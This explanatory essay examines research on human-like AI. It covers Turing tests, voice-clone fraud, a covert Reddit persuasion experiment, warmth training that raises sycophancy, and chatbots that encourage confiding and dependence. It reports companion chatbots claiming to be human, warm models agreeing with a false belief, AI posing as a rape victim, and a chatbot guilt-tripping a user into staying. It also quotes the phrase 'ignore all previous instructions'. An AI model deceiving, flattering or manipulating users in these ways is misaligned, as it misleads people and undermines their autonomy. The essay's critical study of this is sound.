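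A reasonable way to test the shorthand is to check whether it leads readers to expect the right behavior. A reader told that "the assistant thinks the flight leaves from gate 12" would expect it to print gate 12 on the itinerary, and it probably will. A reader told that "Nora is sorry" would expect some effort to do better next time, as they would from a person. If the cancellation doesn't change how the system or the airline behaves, that expectation is wrong and the description misleads. By this test, many statements about what a system is trying to do are fair, more so since systems began to carry out long tasks without help.

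The test works much less well for experience. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about sadness in the right places whether or not it feels anything, so success in predicting those sentences is no evidence of feeling. Freire and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were a 1 percent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25 percent that they would by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. Someone who gave such estimates could consistently think that users who attribute experience to today's systems are mistaken and that future users might not be.

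Treating a chatbot as a person can also hide what people like about it. Ibrahim and Cheng cite research in which users enjoyed talking to a chatbot because it would not judge them and they could not hurt it. Those users responded socially to the program but also relied on it not being human.

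## When a system is mistaken for a person

Users can enjoy the fact that a chatbot isn't human only if they know it isn't, and deception about identity takes that knowledge away. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe such deception as giving people "a false belief that the model is a real person". People can also be wrong about which person they are dealing with, as when a caller sounds like someone's daughter but isn't her. Either mistake counts as deception about identity if someone caused it deliberately, or knew about it and let it stand.

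A user who says good night to an app they know is software is not deceived in this way, though the app may mislead them about other things. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) discusses a broader idea called "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which designers use false human-like signals to exploit people's ingrained reactions. One of its examples is an imagined robot that covers its eyes but keeps recording through a camera in its neck. People in the room know it is a robot but wrongly believe it has stopped watching.

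### Four hard cases

Someone who picks Oscar Wilde from a menu of characters knows that Wilde is dead, so the character's claim to be human is part of the performance. It becomes deception if the user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human and the reply stays in character. A child, for example, may never have been quite sure. Software can't always distinguish a sincere question from one asked as part of the role-play. When in doubt, it seems better to break character, because spoiling a scene does less harm than leaving someone with a false belief.

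When a bank employee reads an AI-drafted reply, agrees with it and sends it under her own name, the customer is right to think that a person answered. The email could be identical if the software sent fifty replies a minute under her name, but the customer would then be mistaken in thinking that somebody had considered the complaint. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical personal version of this automated arrangement, in which a virtual chief of staff answers email as its owner would, "with recipients none the wiser". The recipients have not agreed to this, although the owner has and could still answer for what the emails promise.

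A cloned voice can be used without deceiving anyone about who is speaking. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who have lost the ability to speak and use a synthetic copy of their own voice. The sound is artificial, but the listener is right about who is talking. A fraudster who types lines for a clone of a stranger's daughter's voice deceives the listener about who is talking, but could truthfully answer yes to "Am I talking to a person?" The paper also describes Daisy, a voice persona that the phone company O2 released to waste scammers' time. Daisy deceives scammers about its identity, but most people would probably forgive that.

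The last case is a chatbot modelled on a dead grandmother, which Wellyanto and colleagues imagine her grandchildren consulting for advice. The grandchildren know that she has died, so they aren't deceived about who is replying. An old friend who hadn't heard about her death and got a reply from her account would be. The grandchildren may still believe that the advice is what she would have given, but research by Peng and colleagues, which Wellyanto and colleagues cite, gives reason to doubt this. It tested "digital twins", models built from more than 500 survey answers per person. The twins' answers to other questions correlated only weakly with those of the people they copied (0.20, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

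### How believable text has become

In a standard Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, then decides which is human. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 of these tests with students and paid online participants. Each lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73 percent of the time. The rate was 56 percent for Meta's LLaMa 3.1 and 23 percent for ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

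A score of 50 percent would mean that interrogators couldn't tell the model from a person, so 73 percent means that GPT-4.5 seemed more human to them than the real people did. Interrogators compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines write, and real people don't always fit that idea. The researchers had also told the model to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, while the human witnesses got no such coaching. When the prompt told GPT-4.5 to pass as human without describing a character, its score fell to 36 percent.

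Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with games of 15 minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5, which interrogators had picked 73 percent of the time in the five-minute games, so the drop to 59 percent may reflect the change of model as much as the extra time.

Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), however, set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human. GPT-4 was an older model, and given the 15-minute results, time alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that recent studies use a very simple version of the test, in which rigid turns and short messages hide a machine's weaknesses. This also applies to Jones and Bergen's game, which capped messages at 300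 characters. The objection is a good one about intelligence, but it matters less for deception, because many exchanges with strangers online are just as short.

Tests in other formats have had similar results. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats of four for three minutes at a time, and found that people still sometimes took models for humans. They also summarize *Human or Not?*, an online game in which more than 1.5 million players guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. Players were right 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent when their partner was a bot. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests across six tasks, including conversation, and concluded that the gap between humans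 and AI is narrowing.

Experience with chatbots did not reliably help Jones and Bergen's interrogators find the machine, and neither did age or education. Most made small talk, which worked poorly. The most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which few people would do when meeting someone new. All the interrogators also knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine. People with no reason to suspect one would probably do worse, although they may have weeks to notice something odd. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that people should be "much less confident" that strangers online are human.

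Imitating a particular person to that person's friends is harder. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In 10 rounds, the system and a human friend each imitated the author, and the interrogators preferred the system in 7. In another 20 rounds, the system competed with the author, whom the interrogators correctly picked 13 times. Both results could be due to chance; 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. The rounds also had set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, partly to prevent the interrogators from identifying the author with questions a suspicious friend would ask, such as what last year's birthday present was.

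### Cloned and synthetic voices

Voice cloning is cheap and needs little audio. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial tool that costs as little as $5 a month, and ran two studies with 604 listeners. In the first, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered yes about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener answered yes only 11 percent of the time, so listeners weren't just answering yes to every pair.

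In the second study, listeners knew that some voices were artificial. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, when guessing would give 50 percent. Lavan and colleagues found an even smaller difference between clones and real voices. Their listeners labelled clones as human 58 percent of the time and real recordings 62 percent. Synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person were easier to spot. Listeners labelled them as human 41 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for real voices in the same experiment.

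In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard the opening lines of scam calls and correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The scripts included "um" and short pauses, which many listeners took as signs of a person. The study had only 22 listeners and two human speakers, so a couple of odd-sounding voices could have produced the result. Most listeners labelled five of the eight human recordings as AI, so a real caller in trouble might not be believed.

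These listeners judged short recordings of people they didn't know. Parents who have heard their daughter's voice for years might do better, though perhaps not when she seems to be crying and the phone connection is bad.

Live conversation has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), volunteers talked with nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 397 people then judged recordings of the dialogues. The judges took the systems for human only 7 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real people speaking English and 70 percent for real people speaking Chinese. The content was nearly as good as a person's, but mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress and a lack of fillers and hesitation made the systems recognizable. The researchers collected these judgments by September 2025, so newer systems may do better. A fraudster may not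 need a live system, because one convincing sentence prepared in advance can be enough to frighten a parent.

### Answers to "Are you human?"

The obvious way to avoid this mistake is to ask the system whether it is human. In January 2021 Gros and colleagues asked several systems this question in 100 different wordings. Amazon's Alexa confirmed that it was not human 15 times and Google Assistant 35 times. Blender, a research chatbot trained on human conversations, did so 8 times, and 43 times after the researchers gave it a persona that stressed being a chatbot. The systems that failed to confirm this did not necessarily claim to be human, and people who bought a smart speaker know what it is. California already had a law against some kinds of bot deception, so the researchers wanted to make it easier to build systems that answer honestly.

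They suggested that Blender did poorly because people talking to each other almost never say they are machines, so the training data contains few examples. A program based on BERT could usually recognize when someone was asking whether they were talking to a machine. It sorted about 95 percent of the test sentences correctly, including decoys such as "Do you know about robotics?" If a product still gets this wrong in 2026, the more likely reason is that its makers wanted it to stay in character or didn't check.

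Some companion chatbots still say they are human. In *The Ticker Tape* in early November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips collected replies from five companion services. On Character.AI, one character replied "Yes, I am", with a remark about time travel, and an Oscar Wilde character replied "I am quite human, I assure you". On Nastia, one chatbot's reply began "I'm not quite human", while another's included "yes, I'm human" and "fully flesh and blood". Characters on Nomi and Kindroid also claimed to be human, at least at first. Pi said it was an AI.

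A handful of screenshots can't show how often such systems deny being machines, but these do show that two chatbots on one service can give opposite answers. Few adults would believe the Wilde reply. The "flesh and blood" reply is more troubling because it answered a polite, direct question and had no fantastical element, such as time travel or a dead playwright, to suggest a game. The chatbot then asked what had made the user wonder, which turned the conversation back to the user's doubts.

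Asking a system whether it is human helps only if whoever runs it wants users to know the truth. Interrogators asked directly in 19 percent of Jones and Bergen's games, but the models had been instructed to convince them that they were talking to a human.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters give a symbol called a delta to anyone who persuades them. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts, without telling anyone, from November 2024 to March 2025. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject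 to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the comments were three to six times more persuasive than those written by people.

Some of these accounts had invented identities, whereas many deceptions of this kind involve only a failure to disclose that the writer is a machine. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They had also read the comments before posting them to screen out harmful ones. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen."

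Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's spam filters had already hidden posts from 21 of the 34 accounts but missed the other 13. The forum's moderators accepted some research. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* quotes them approving of an earlier OpenAI study that used an offline archive of the forum.

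The deltas are good evidence that AI comments can change minds outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the deception. To measure that effect, the team would have needed to show similar readers the same comments with an AI label. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how many deltas readers gave for good arguments and how many they gave because they thought a rape survivor had written the comment.

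The researchers wronged the members who gave a delta, even if those members lost nothing or ended up with a better-founded opinion. The members had come to argue with people, and the researchers used their time and trust for something they had not agreed to. A member who answered the supposed survivor by describing a real assault would have been confiding in a research team. Members were wronged whether or not they ever found out. Any loss, such as money, private information or distress on learning the truth, has to be measured separately. A survey that found no lasting distress would be good news about the loss, but it would not make the experiment acceptable.

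### Romance and family-emergency fraud

In romance-baiting fraud, a scammer builds an online relationship with someone in order to take their money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of these scams. They also ran a week-long study in which participants chatted with either human operators or an AI agent, without knowing which. Participants trusted the agent more than the human operators and were more likely to do what it asked, with 46 percent complying. Commercial safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations the researchers tested.

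Doing what a chat partner asks in a study is very different from sending them one's savings, so the 46 percent is not an estimate of how many victims would pay. The study is more informative about the earlier stage of the fraud, the days of friendly messages. This stage takes a criminal gang the most labour, and software can keep up thousands of such conversations at once.

*Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* describes family-emergency fraud, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to convince the victim that a relative or close friend urgently needs money. The study found that listeners were too ready to decide that two clips came from one speaker when the voices were young or female, which would help a caller posing as a granddaughter. Barrington and colleagues, however, found more "same speaker" answers for male voices, so it would be unwise to assume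 that any group's voices are safe from imitation.

A scam call can work even if the victim doubts that the caller is genuine. Bhatti and colleagues cite a study of telephone scams in which people often complied even though they voiced suspicion. A father who is 70 percent sure that a call in his daughter's voice is fake may still pay because of the 30 percent chance that she is in trouble. Tests of whether listeners can spot a cloned voice are therefore a poor guide to how many would send money. Hanging up and calling the daughter's own number would protect him better than listening more carefully.

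The same technology can target thousands of people at once. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call imitating President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the audio for $150. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried them was fined $1 million. The calls wronged everyone they misled, including people who voted anyway, but the fines don't show how many people stayed home because of them.

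### Where only the content matters

A reasonable objection to treating all undisclosed AI text as deception is that often only the content matters. A correct bug fix works whoever wrote it, and few people care who wrote the opening hours on a website. Labels could also do some harm by leading readers to reject an argument they would otherwise have found convincing. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, but they were less likely to agree with those they believed were AI-generated, whatever the true source. They identified the source correctly less than 75 percent of the time.

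r/ChangeMyView looks like an ideal place for this objection, since its members are supposed to judge arguments. One way to test it is to take away the supposed author and see how much of the comment still stands. An argument about the effects of a tax might lose nothing. A comment that begins by describing the writer's own rape loses most of its force, because it is testimony, and testimony is evidence only if someone had the experience. Product reviews and job references fail the test for the same reason. Numbers matter as well. Ten accounts that agree look like ten people who reached a conclusion separately, when one team may be running all of them.

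Even a plain argument usually contains facts that readers don't check, because they assume the writer did. Some of them would have checked if they had known that a language model wrote the argument. How much checking the same content needs depends on where it came from.

The bias that *A moral Turing test* found may well be unfair to good arguments. But hiding the source leaves that bias uncorrected and takes the decision away from readers, including those with sound reasons to want a human reply. The objection holds best when readers can check everything that matters, or an accountable person already has, and when nothing in the text implies a writer with feelings or experiences. A bank's automated email about its branch hours easily meets these conditions, but one that begins "I was so sorry to read about your husband" does not, even if every fact in it is correct.

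## Misplaced trust in human-like systems

Misplaced trust means relying on a system more than its abilities warrant. A bank customer can trust an email too much even when they know that software wrote it. How much someone relies on a system can change without any change in how reliable it is, and vice versa.

Suppose a user accepts 90 of every 100 answers from a system that is right 70 times out of 100. Even if every answer the user rejects is wrong, 20 of the accepted answers are wrong. A user who can't tell good answers from bad will accept about 27 wrong ones (90 × 0.3) and reject about 7 right ones. Accepting only 70 answers wouldn't solve the problem unless the user also knew which ones to doubt, because a user choosing at random would still accept about 21 wrong ones.

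Seeming human could widen the gap between how much people trust a system and how accurate it is by making them accept more of its answers. The gap could also widen if whatever makes a system friendlier also makes it less accurate.

### Credit for intelligence and credit for feelings

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Half concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and half concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

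The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, which let the researchers control its accuracy. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time.

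People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice considerably more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious, in answer to a separate question, took no more advice than others, although they said they trusted it more in general. Researchers who only asked people about their trust would have missed this difference between what people said and what they did.

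These are correlations, so they don't show what caused what. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT may both think it intelligent and follow its advice. People who credit a system with memory or knowledge may also only believe that it is good at quizzes. The task was factual, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that crediting a system with feelings might matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health.

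These participants may not have trusted the advice too much. It was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as their own first answers, so switching neither helped nor hurt them on average. The real ChatGPT, which they thought they were consulting, would probably have done much better on country populations, and if so, they trusted it too little.

### Following faulty advice

Misplaced trust is easier to see when researchers make some of the advice wrong on purpose. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle of this type, five printers need five minutes to print five posters, and the solver must work out how long 100 printers need to print 100 posters. The answer is five minutes, but many people think of 100.

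Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when it was instructed to give the right answer and 32 percent when it was instructed to give the wrong one. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

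Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, since some of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 46 to 32 percent is a fairer measure. The second experiment tested time pressure, and the third tested payment for correct answers with immediate feedback. These conditions changed the scores but did not remove the pattern.

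Access to AI can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants with access to AI advice almost stopped giving that answer, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy helped somewhat, as participants then sought less advice and got more answers right. This suggests that they could have judged for themselves before but hadn't made the effort.

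None of this shows that seeming human causes misplaced trust. Shaw and Nave did not vary how human their chatbot seemed, so their participants might have followed a plain list of answers just as readily. People may even trust advice because it comes from a machine. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which just knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to rely on it too much in risky decisions. Making a system seem less human would not reduce that kind of trust.

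### Experiments that change the cues

To test whether human-like features affect trust, researchers have to vary them and keep the rest of the system the same. Colombatto and colleagues review several earlier experiments of this kind. People trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had features such as a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affects how well a car drives. People were also slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes. But in another study, human-like features affected what people said about their trust more than their behavior, which depended more on whether the advice was accurate.

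Describing a system in human-like terms has a limited effect on how much people trust it. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) compared human-like descriptions of systems with plainer ones. When asked which they would personally trust more, people chose the system described as thinking or knowing in 363 of 642 choices, or 57 percent. Descriptions that used biological metaphors or presented the system as an agent made no reliable difference. One of the researchers, Bender, has long warned against human-like descriptions, so the team had no obvious reason to play down their effects. The study tested only descriptions of systems, and a system's own replies might affect people differently.

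Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, varied the replies given to 1,530 American adults. Some participants got text only and others got text with speech, and the system called itself either "I" or "The system". The youngest of the four generations compared, adults aged 18 to 26, had consistently lower scores than the others. An average across all ages could therefore hide differences in how people react to a voice or a pronoun.

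The clearest evidence that a chatbot's manner affects trust concerns warmth. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi et al., 2026) varied how warm, competent and empathetic chatbots were. Warmth and cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of what someone thinks or feels) both predicted trust. Affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) did not predict how far people relied on the chatbot as a source of knowledge. A chatbot seems to gain more trust by appearing to understand a user's problem than by appearing to share the user's feelings.

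Outside such experiments, a system's manner is hard to separate from its competence. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants' trust in automation rose after they had used a chatbot, and the researchers credited both its competence and its human-likeness. Because the study compared the same people before and after, it can't show how much each contributed, or whether the extra trust was a mistake rather than a reasonable response to discovering that the tool works.

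### Training a model to be warm

If people trust warm systems more, it matters whether warmth makes the systems less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style with the same meaning, then trained each model further on the rewritten replies. The retrained models' replies scored higher for warmth on a measure from the same paper as HumT, and human raters also found them warmer.

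The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models answered between 4 and 35 percent of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The same increase would lower the accuracy of the system in the earlier example from 70 to about 63 percent. A user who accepted 90 of its answers at random would then accept about 34 wrong ones instead of 27, even while trusting the system no more than before.

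The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when it stated a false belief, but shrank to 5.2 points when it expressed admiration or deference. In one illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees with them.

To check whether extra training of any kind might damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so the loss of accuracy seems to come from warmth. Warm replies were also shorter, but this explained little of the difference. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower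 on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the pattern from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. Human raters may also reward kindness over correctness. If either explanation is right, a system could still be both warm and accurate. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, though they did not test this.

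It is uncertain how far the result applies to the assistants of late 2026. The models date from 2024, and large companies may use more sophisticated training. Simply instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects. However, a small company building a companion app may well use methods like those in the study. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether users believed the wrong answers, so the case that warmth causes misplaced trust still relies on combining their finding about accuracy with other researchers' findings about trust.

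### Why people confide in chatbots

People also trust a system when they tell it secrets. Takuya Maeda and Luke Stark name four features of chatbots that can encourage this: illusory rapport, performative confidence, simulated empathy and illusory oversight. For example, Ruth, the nurse in the invented family chat, might come home from a night shift and tell a chatbot about a medication error she hasn't reported.

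Illusory rapport is the false impression of a mutual relationship. The chatbot has asked about Ruth's shifts all week, and people usually open up to friends who show that sort of interest. Maeda (2024), in *Misplaced Capabilities*, lists phrases that create this impression, such as "So what do you think?" and "You got this!" Maeda calls the result "parasocial trust", a one-sided trust that makes a chatbot seem closer and more reliable than it is. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, add that friendliness can make fallible information seem trustworthy.

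Performative confidence is a confident tone that has little to do with whether a statement is true. If Ruth asks whether the conversation is private, a model can fluently assure her that it is without any information about what the company does with its records. GPT-4 often hedged in the study of faux pas stories, so *Technological folie à deux* (2025) goes too far in writing that chatbots "invariably" sound confident. A confident tone can also affect how confident users are in their own judgments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment in which people's confidence rose and fell with the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had used a highly confident system remained more confident after they stopped using it.

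The chatbot's sympathetic reply simulates empathy and makes Ruth feel safe enough to continue. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that such systems "feel understanding, but do not understand". As the tests of emotional knowledge showed, a model may identify Ruth's fear correctly. Sympathy from a colleague usually suggests some willingness to protect her, so the greater risk is that she will wrongly take the chatbot's sympathy as evidence of the same.

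Illusory oversight is a user's mistaken impression that they control what happens to their information. For example, a user might open a temporary chat and assume that the company will keep nothing. F-Secure's *Your AI may feel like a friend* warns that such modes can give a misleading sense of control. It also cites a 2026 study in which 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party during a single session. The figure doesn't show whether that information included what users had typed. F-Secure sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject.

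Rapport does not always make people more open. Cox and Jacobsen (2025) compared a chatbot that behaved like a stranger with one that behaved as if it already knew the user. Participants liked the anonymity of the stranger and felt less judged, while the familiar chatbot sometimes seemed intrusive. When the chatbots asked for facts before asking about feelings, participants enjoyed the familiar one more. Ruth might therefore confess to a chatbot because it isn't a person who could think less of her, but she could still be wrong about who can read the transcript.

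In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) accept that the effects of human-like design are often harmless, but warn that emotional connections can threaten users' privacy and autonomy. Privacy is at risk even when the chatbot gives good advice. It might sensibly tell Ruth to report the error, but she would still have given a company information that could end her career.

### False beliefs and autonomy

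In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani (2024) argues that chatbots diminish users' autonomy when nobody discloses that they are machines. Autonomy here means directing one's life by one's own judgment and values. In *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani (2025) applies the argument to chatbots' human-like attributes, which can mislead even users who know they are dealing with a machine. The argument is that human-like chatbots give users false beliefs, that users make decisions because of these beliefs, and that such decisions are less autonomous.

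The number of users who hold the false beliefs varies by attribute. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, 43 percent of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and half gave it 6 or less out of 100. But Colombatto and colleagues also cite research in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to credit it with more mental capacities. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that the way a system is introduced also affects these beliefs. Philosophers and scientists still dispute whether any AI system could be conscious, so Marchegiani's argument is stronger for simpler mistakes, such as the belief that a chatbot worries about a user between conversations.

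The beliefs also have to affect what people do. One test is whether the user would have decided differently had they known the facts. Ruth probably would have if she confided because she thought someone cared about her and would keep her secret, but not if she knew nobody was listening and wanted to put her thoughts in order. For factual advice, the evidence goes against the argument, because people who credited ChatGPT with more feelings were slightly less likely to follow its advice in a geography quiz. Decisions about what to confide may be different, and this correlation doesn't show whether they are.

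The claim that false beliefs reduce autonomy is too broad. Someone who misses a bus because of an old timetable is mistaken but still running her own life. The claim is more convincing when someone else produces the belief, or leaves it uncorrected, and benefits from the result. If a company has its chatbot print "I care about you" because users then reveal more, the company is partly steering their decisions, and users who don't know this can't take it into account. This narrower argument applies only to some chatbots and some users, but it is easier to defend than a general case against human-like design.

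Freire and colleagues are particularly concerned about epistemic autonomy, the ability to form beliefs through one's own judgment. They argue that seeing a human-like mind behind a system's output can distort how people interpret it. However, Shaw and Nave's participants may have given up some of this autonomy just by believing the chatbot's answer was right, without any false belief about its feelings or character.

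### When more reliance is warranted

It is often sensible to believe a system whose answers are usually right. Patients follow their doctors' advice without checking the research, and few people would say these patients have lost their autonomy. As systems become more accurate, the same level of reliance becomes less of a mistake.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt AI answers with little scrutiny, but they accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their own results support this more strongly than the phrase suggests. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall (the average of 71 and 31.5), compared with 46 percent for people without it. If p is the share of puzzles that the chatbot gets right, access helps whenever

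71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8

which is true when p is above about 0.36. This assumes that people would use the chatbot in the same way however accurate it was. Even so, participants who followed far too many wrong answers still came out ahead.

The reply is therefore good for quiz questions and puzzles, but an average may not show where the errors occur. The increase in the warm models' errors was larger when users were sad or already mistaken, and these users may be especially reluctant to doubt a sympathetic answer. Someone who has had a hundred good recipes from an assistant may also trust it about a drug dose, where its record could be quite different.

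People don't necessarily rely more on advice that is more accurate, either. In the country quiz, participants who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to accept it. Relying on a system can also change how much someone needs it. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI recommendations could become worse at making diagnoses without them. The doctors would then have good reason to rely on the AI more, partly because their own skills had declined.

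Greater accuracy is even less of a reason to trust a chatbot with secrets. If a system never made a medical mistake and gave Ruth perfect advice about her patient, the company would still have her confession.

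## Attachment, dependence and emotional influence

Suppose Ruth gets good advice about the medication error and goes on talking to the chatbot after every night shift. Whether this is bad for her depends on why she keeps coming back.

A user may simply be attached to a language system. She looks forward to the conversations, feels calmer after them and would be sad if the company closed the service. People feel much the same about their dogs, and that attachment usually does them good.

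A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when she relies on it for comfort or company and either finds it hard to give up or lets it crowd out other support. She might turn down breakfast with a friend to talk to it, or decide to use it less and find that she can't.

Manipulation through a chatbot is something the company does to the user, whether or not anyone there planned it. Suppose a user named Ruth types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be all alone until morning. Nothing will happen to the chatbot while she sleeps, so the reply gives her no reason to stay up, but it may make her feel guilty enough to do so. One test for manipulation is whether the message would still work on someone who understood exactly how it worked and whom it benefited.

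Attachment, dependence and emotional influence can each occur alone. A user who feels nothing for a chatbot may stay a few minutes longer because its parting message made him curious, and a widower may love a chatbot that never sends messages to keep him from leaving.

Attachment, dependence and emotional influence are most obviously a concern with companion systems, but they may also arise with general-purpose assistants. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of those had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

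### Why knowing it is a machine is not enough

People can become attached to a chatbot without thinking that it is a person or that it cares about them. They mourn celebrities who never knew they existed, and they grow attached to objects. Attachment to objects is more likely when the people close to them don't reliably provide security, according to De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Participants in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI model, yet 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end.

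People can become dependent on a language system without being mistaken about what it is, just as smokers can be addicted to cigarettes they fully understand. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which examined people's chats with AI companions, knew the listener was an AI and was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else".

Manipulation can also work on people who know they are talking to a program, because they often feel guilt or curiosity before they have time to reflect. Freire and colleagues call the impression of a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia". Like a face seen in a cloud, the impression can persist in people who know better, so someone may feel rude for leaving a program mid-conversation and silly for feeling that way.

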